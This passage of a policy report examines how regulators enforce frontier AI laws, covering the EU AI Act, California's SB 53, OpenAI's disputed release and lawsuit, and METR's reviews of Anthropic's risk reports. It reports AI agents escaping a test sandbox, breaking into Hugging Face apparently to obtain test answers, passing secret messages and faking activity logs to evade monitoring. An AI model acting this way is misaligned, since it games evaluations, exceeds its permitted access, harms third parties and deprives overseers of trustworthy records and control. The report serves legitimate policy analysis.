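Developers can also judge the Commission by how it has enforced other laws. The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which since August 2023 has required the largest online platforms to manage risks such as illegal content. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December, and later ones against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph notes that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

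The European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million almost two years after opening the case. The part of the case about illegal content was still open.

An AI Act case opened in December or January would come four or five months after the Commission gained its powers, so the AI Office is roughly keeping pace with the DSA team. At the DSA team's speed, the first fine would come around the end of 2028. By Scholz's estimate of how companies discount the future, a large fine two years away could still deter them. Withdrawing a model after two years would be less useful, because its developer would probably have replaced it.

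Christoph argues that platforms took the DSA more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. That is plausible, but he gives no measure of how their conduct changed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that in January 2026, a month after fining X, the Commission opened another investigation of the company over sexually explicit images made with its AI tool Grok. The Commission was evidently willing to pursue the same company again, but the first fine had not made X careful enough to avoid a second case, though the alleged violation was different.

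The Commission has also announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law for digital markets. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face severe consequences. The Commission has been slow, but it does eventually fine large American firms, so it has a better reputation as a regulator than the Minerals Management Service had. It is less clear that it would fine an AI developer, because each such fine now risks retaliation against the whole EU.

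### Dialogue and the office's capacity

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The office has good reason to do this because much of what it knows about unreleased models comes from the companies that build them, and a company that expects a fine for every admission may write shorter incident reports. Dialogue can also get problems corrected faster than a two-year case.

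But the argument for protecting pilots who report their mistakes applies less well here, because providers of the most advanced models are legally required to report serious incidents and they gain commercially from releasing models sooner. The October requests also show the limits of dialogue, since the AI Office sent them after the companies' voluntary documents had proved inadequate.

The AI Office is small. Stan reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began. The official who spoke to Soares said the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

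These numbers look less alarming relative to the workload. Offshore inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico had thousands of facilities to cover, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, concluded that the office should concentrate on those few companies. The office's main shortage may be expertise. Christoph describes the supply of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models as very thin.

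SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission in July to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet said that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. The reputation calculation earlier in this report gives some support to this, because developers have had little time to form a view of the AI Office, so a few early signs could change it.

Three other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed a second open letter in November. They called on EU leaders to follow the information requests with the full range of enforcement steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The signatories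 campaign for strict enforcement, but their point about self-declaration is hard to dispute, since the capital rules for banks had the same weakness.

### What would test the Commission's credibility

The Commission has only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has not yet left any finding against them unpunished. How it handles their answers will be more informative than the requests themselves.

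Deadlines are the simplest thing to monitor. An outsider would need to know when each answer was due, whether the company met the deadline, and how the office responded if the company missed it. None of this appears to be public, so outsiders cannot calculate the escalation rate described earlier. The Commission could publish the number of late answers without revealing any company's secrets.

Incomplete answers are a harder test for the office. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail once, which was reasonable while it was learning about unfamiliar incidents. A third or fourth round of similar questions would start to resemble the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. If an answer were misleading, the Commission could fine the company for that alone and might avoid much of the argument about testing.

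The first compulsory evaluation would probably do more for the office's reputation than another warning about recalls. It would show that the office can gain access to a model when it chooses, with little disruption to European customers, and it would give officials evidence that did not come from the developer. The first fine need not be enormous if developers respond like the paper mills Shimshack and Ward studied, but AI developers are much richer and may ignore a small fine.

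The companies that received the copyright questions may provide an earlier test than OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers have had to publish a training-data summary for new models since August 2025, and anyone can check whether they have done so. A model already on sale can hardly count as research. If some of these companies still have no summary by the summer of 2027 and none has paid a fine, every other developer will be able to see that.

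## California's SB 53 and the lawsuit against OpenAI

The European Commission can test an AI model, restrict it or fine its developer on its own authority. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, depends mostly on documents that developers write about themselves, and the state has to sue before it can collect a penalty. Two disputes tested the law in 2026. In February an advocacy group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules, and in July OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. The state has announced no penalty under SB 53 for either, but in November it sued OpenAI under older laws.

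### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any frontier developer, meaning a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is a thousand times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The strictest duties and all the civil penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law requires the framework to cover certain topics, but the company chooses what to promise. It can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September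 2025* (2025), also bans misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All these documents are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed.

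Employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents can report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General, and their employer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. These protections matter because SB 53 created no inspectors, so the state will rarely learn of a broken promise unless the developer, an employee or an outside group points it out.

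Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in that much in about 17.5 hours.

The law is mild because legislators and the governor wanted it that way. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 much narrower and "very light-touch", and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. According to a transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener told a hearing that the bill would no longer let the Attorney General issue regulations. The Attorney General therefore has to test any unclear duty in court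 or wait for the legislature to amend the law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. OpenAI had promised safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke a promise that SB 53 had made legally binding a month earlier.

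OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not be sure how autonomous the model was. OpenAI says it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on indirect measures.

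The good-faith exception in SB 53 covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework. To defeat a claim that it didn't follow its framework, OpenAI would probably have to show that it read the framework correctly, not just in good faith. But a judge may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a promise that has two plausible meanings, so a law that lets companies write their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by publishing a clearer framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, implied this when he pointed out how little SB 53 requires of developers.

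The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over the release seems to have followed. This is not enough evidence to call it forbearance, because nobody in the state government has publicly concluded that OpenAI broke the law. Officials may have looked into the complaint and agreed with OpenAI, or they may never have investigated it.

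Other developers can't tell which of these happened. They saw a detailed public accusation followed by ten months of silence. The office has a fair reason to keep investigations quiet, since some of the companies it looks into will have done nothing wrong. But other firms then give it no credit for a careful investigation that ends without a lawsuit.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. Hundreds of agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped it and reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it realised it had lost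 control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident in SB 53 | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
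| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported theft of weights, and no injuries |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
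| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

The first three categories all require serious harm. SB 53 names autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from human control among the dangers it is meant to address, but under these categories a developer could repeatedly lose control of its models without having to report it, provided nobody was hurt and the damage stayed small. Excluding these incidents gives up the main benefit of incident reporting, which is learning from near misses. Under a similar rule for airlines, the United crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles in 1974 would not have had to report it.

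The intrusion came closer to the fourth category, which requires no harm. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

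The state has a better argument under the last condition of the fourth category, because it can say that an attack on five datasets did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. A critic could reply that agents able to evade monitoring and break into a company are much of what worried the law's supporters. Snow gave his opinion before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs, so he may not have known how strong the case for the fourth category was. A spokesperson for his office later defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

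### Attempts to strengthen the law

On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, but it fits the agents' use of a public wiki in Graz as a message board less well, because they may not have touched anything confidential there.

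According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, warned that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had itself argued in 2025 that young companies often could not absorb such costs. The objection would be weaker if legislators applied the new duties only to companies above the $500 million threshold. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary, even if OpenAI benefited from them.

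California has since passed related laws, but none appears to have lowered SB 53's reporting threshold. On 9 September Newsom signed two AI auditing bills, which OpenAI supported. One sets criteria for organisations that independently verify AI systems, and the other requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Later that month he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

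A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which left out the Hugging Face intrusion. The Office of Emergency Services can't lower that definition's threshold either, because the law lets it write regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules.

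### The lawsuit of 16 November

State attorneys general responded to the intrusion without waiting for better reporting rules. In early August, fifteen of them demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the intrusion, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company disclosed the intrusion.

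In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it misled customers and the public about its safeguards.

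Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. Some of the others may have been trivial. But if the state's view of the Hugging Face intrusion is right, OpenAI could leave even fairly serious incidents unreported without breaking SB 53's reporting rule.

Bonta says OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. According to him, it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Less than seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, which is not long for a large request, so a judge may attribute OpenAI's response to ordinary legal caution rather than obstruction.

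OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The independent reports support him only in part, because METR and Redwood had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

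### Why Bonta used older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The opening allegations don't mention SB 53 either, and news reports of the remedies Bonta wants include no SB 53 penalty. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, which can include violations of other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. If those policies include its published framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53, even if OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion.

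The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers. If the court counted every misled customer as a violation by each entity and there were 100,000 of them, the total would be $500 million.

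Court orders may matter more to OpenAI than any of these sums. Bonta wants a judge to make the company stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and remove the danger to the public. SB 53 provides only for a penalty after a violation. An order that restricted risky tests until OpenAI could contain its models would work more like the FAA's cap on 737 MAX production. Bonta probably chose the laws he sued under partly because they give him a chance of winning such an order. He may also have wanted to avoid arguing over what counts as a critical safety incident.

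Bonta faces other difficulties instead. A judge will have to decide whether a failed experiment inside a company can be a public nuisance, which concerns rights shared by a whole community. Bonta argues that escaped agents could endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. OpenAI can respond that nuisance law deals with actual interference, and that the agents reached only a few organisations.

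### What other developers could learn

California moved quickly compared with other regulators. The FAA charged Boeing for missing its settlement targets only after the five-year agreement had expired, and the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers about the same intrusion in early December. A developer that thought California would never take a large local employer to court now has good reason to reconsider. But California has only requested a sanction, and if the case lasts for years or ends in a small settlement, developers may go back to taking the threat of enforcement less seriously.

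Bonta also acted only after an attack on another company had become international news. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, but no rule required it to tell the state. Other developers could conclude that California punishes embarrassing accidents but not the carelessness that precedes them. They can learn little from the suit about whether the state would enforce SB 53 over a missing safeguard or a misleading safety report before anyone was hurt.

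The lawsuit may also discourage other developers from being candid. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta put it at the centre of his case. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" at a press conference. A rival's lawyers might now advise it to keep fewer records of escapes, or to define escapes more narrowly. But Bonta also attacked OpenAI for withholding information, so secrecy is risky too. Requiring developers to report all serious escapes in confidence would ease the problem, since they could not avoid the requirement by staying quiet and would not be volunteering evidence against themselves. SB 53 already keeps incident reports confidential, but it requires very few of them.

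Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but the November suit names neither company. Bonta may have good reasons for leaving them out, such as the scale of the attack on Hugging Face or OpenAI's response to his subpoenas. His office says it is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. If he never explains why he treated the companies differently, other developers won't know whether safer testing or better public relations would protect them.

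The missing incident report mainly reflects a gap in the rule. On the state's reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion, so the Office of Emergency Services had no reporting violation to excuse. If the fourth category did apply, the office made a legal mistake similar to that of the Hong Kong official who wrongly believed that the law did not cover fire resistance. Bonta's use of other laws isn't forbearance either, because he is seeking a sanction for the same conduct.

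Since January, however, the Attorney General has had the power to enforce SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. The lawsuit may produce evidence about whether OpenAI followed its framework before and during the July tests. If that evidence shows a clear violation, and Bonta neither seeks the SB 53 penalty nor wins a comparable sanction under the older laws, developers would have their first clear example of forbearance under SB 53.

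## Whether frontier AI oversight is repeating the pattern

The lack of fines under the new AI laws does not yet count as forbearance, because neither California nor the European Commission has publicly recorded a violation by a frontier AI developer and then failed to act on it.

It is also weak evidence of how strict these regulators will be. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, while the Minerals Management Service (MMS) took 13 months on average to complete a penalty case. Even a strict regulator would probably have collected nothing after four months, so developers have no reason yet to change their estimate of the chance of punishment. For now, it is more useful to ask whether AI regulators face the conditions that led earlier ones to hold back.

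### Conditions shared with the earlier cases

AI regulators depend heavily on what developers discover about their own models. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and found a fourth break-in from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Boeing hid facts about MCAS, whereas a regulator that had questioned Anthropic on 31 July would have been misinformed by an honest answer.

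Expertise outside the companies is scarce. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, according to Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The developers are often unsure themselves, which was less of a problem in the earlier industries. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to establish how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and reports that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about the evidence. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models also now score too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area for the results to be informative, a problem that more inspectors would not solve.

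MMS had to raise revenue from the companies it policed, and federal officials who oversee AI may face a similar conflict because the US government wants a strong AI industry. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The EU has less reason to protect American developers, though it has to consider American retaliation.

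The most severe sanctions would have harmful side effects. Withdrawing a popular model would disrupt customers who had done nothing wrong, much as closing a bank does. Stopping one developer might also help its rivals abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A regulator could avoid some of these effects by acting before a model's release, when no customer depends on it. An order at that stage would spare existing business, as the FAA's cap on 737 MAX production did.

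Finally, developers write some of their own rules and can change them, whereas a bank cannot rewrite its capital requirement when its capital runs low. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of Encode complained about the latest version of Anthropic's main safety document, its responsible scaling policy. Calvin objected that it dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Updated thresholds are not necessarily weaker, because old ones can become useless as models improve.

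### METR's findings about Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but it has no power to punish the company. In October, three of its staff examined the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This reassurance is temporary, since each new model is likely to be more capable.

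The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report.

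METR had made a similar complaint in May about the previous report's section on automated research. METR (2026) accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. The report had relied on a small survey of staff and counted one missing response as negative. A regulator might log the October complaint as a repeat finding, though the two reviews concerned different dangers.

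Anthropic does respond to criticism. It revised its first sabotage risk report several times during the review process that led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). However, Anthropic announced its biggest recent change five days before the October review came out, not in response to it. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR staff would get employee-like access, which Amodei had promised in September.

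Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. Under the terms that applied to the October review, Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it did not do so or remove anything.

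With its new access, METR came closer to saying that Anthropic had missed a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers cannot easily judge this for themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers know about the removals because METR had secured the right to disclose them.

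No law attached a consequence to any of these conclusions, and neither California nor the Commission has to act when an evaluator criticizes a risk report. METR had not concluded that Anthropic had broken a law or that its models posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators therefore had no violation to excuse, and Anthropic learned little about how they would treat one.

As with NASA and the pilots, METR's lack of power may help it, because Anthropic may disclose more to METR than to an agency that could fine it. If METR's conclusions automatically led to sanctions, companies might disclose less or choose a more lenient evaluator. Legally required access would reduce this problem, because a company could not withdraw access after a bad review.

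### The comparison with bank supervisors

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges rejected the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges also doubted METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It accepts free use of the companies' models for research, but no cash.

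Gyges's point about authority is correct and important. The doubts about independence are also reasonable, but METR has twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Gyges also makes bank supervision sound more effective than it often is. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal powers and still let its problems continue, so giving METR the same powers would not guarantee that it used them.

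### Differences from the earlier industries

Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so a regulator's workload is manageable and each case is highly visible. Dropping a case against OpenAI would attract far more attention than withdrawing a citation on an oil platform.

Frontier AI oversight already receives intense publicity. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, a blogger had analysed it by the next day, and METR publicly criticised it two months later. In bank supervision, little of this would be public. Publicity can improve compliance, as OSHA's press releases did, but outsiders can react only to what they are allowed to see, and the public version did not include the evidence that made METR doubt Anthropic's monitoring.

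Developers have also asked for regulation. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed, and OpenAI wants that law to cover models still in testing. This sets them apart from the oil companies that opposed detailed rules on cementing, and it should make stricter AI laws easier to pass.

It is a less reliable guide to how developers will behave once a regulator accuses them. California, for example, accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation. Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to Calvin, the draft also seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block an AI system. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled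 the matter better.

### Whether new laws would make a finding count

Two state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

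*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. None has passed. Amodei published his own outline in November.

| Law or proposal | Main addition | What could follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety frameworks and fast incident reports | The state may seek a fine, up to $1 million for a first violation |
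| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly independent audits | The audit is compulsory, but a bad result does not itself impose a penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Federal evaluations, without binding safety standards | The government may block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Congress) | Approval before an advanced model's release | The developer cannot release the model until the government approves it |
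| SAFE AI Act (Congress) | Government evaluators inside companies | The government may block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers are liable for some harms |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators | The government may block risky training, and a much stronger model triggers a waiting period |

Most of these designs would produce more findings but leave officials free to ignore them. Illinois's audits, for example, would give the state a regular outside opinion on each large developer, but MMS had plenty of findings and was also free to ignore them.

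The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until the regulator approved it, whereas under most laws a dangerous product stays on sale unless the regulator acts. An official who wanted to be lenient would have to sign an approval and could be held responsible for it later. This is a strong safeguard against neglect, but not against bad judgement or pressure, since the 737 MAX also required approval and the FAA granted it.

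The SAFE AI Act would partly bypass the regulator by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company such as Hugging Face might then be able to seek compensation even if the government took no action. Liability works best when someone has suffered a loss and can prove it. It would do less to address a weak risk report or a near miss, and a developer could not pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

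Amodei's proposed waiting period comes closest to the automatic triggers that Congress wrote for banks. He suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. No official would have to prove wrongdoing, so doubt about a case would not be a reason to delay enforcement. Someone would still have to define "much stronger", and a developer might avoid the trigger by making several smaller improvements, each just below the threshold. The wait would also depend on a model's ability, not on the quality of the evidence about its safety, so a developer could wait 90 days and still not answer METR's objections unless the law also required it to resolve them.

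### Objections to stronger rules

Critics from opposite sides accuse Amodei of trying to shape regulation in Anthropic's favour. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Other critics object to letting the industry choose its own overseers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether AI companies should be allowed to regulate themselves and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

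Each part of the plan would affect competition differently. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company more, relative to its revenue, than a large one, though a revenue threshold like New York's would spare the smallest. The waiting period would mainly delay whichever company had the strongest model, so it fits poorly with the idea that Amodei only wants to protect a leader. Even so, a developer with a commercial interest in the outcome should not define the trigger.

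Delay can also do harm. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, each month of delay would keep patients waiting longer for treatment. A 90-day wait matters more in AI than in aviation because developers may release several models in a year. But that pace also makes slow enforcement a problem, because a model can easily be replaced before a case about it ends.

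The hardest objection is that regulators might make mistakes. METR had exceptional access and specialist staff, and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government office with less expertise might block a safe model, approve a dangerous one or demand tests that no longer measure anything. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

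An evaluator's mistakes are easier to tolerate if the automatic response is small. When an evaluator judges a developer's evidence inadequate, a law could require a fixed period of extra testing before the next release and let officials decide whether to block the model. A false alarm would then delay the release by weeks, and a developer could not simply publish its next report with the same gap.
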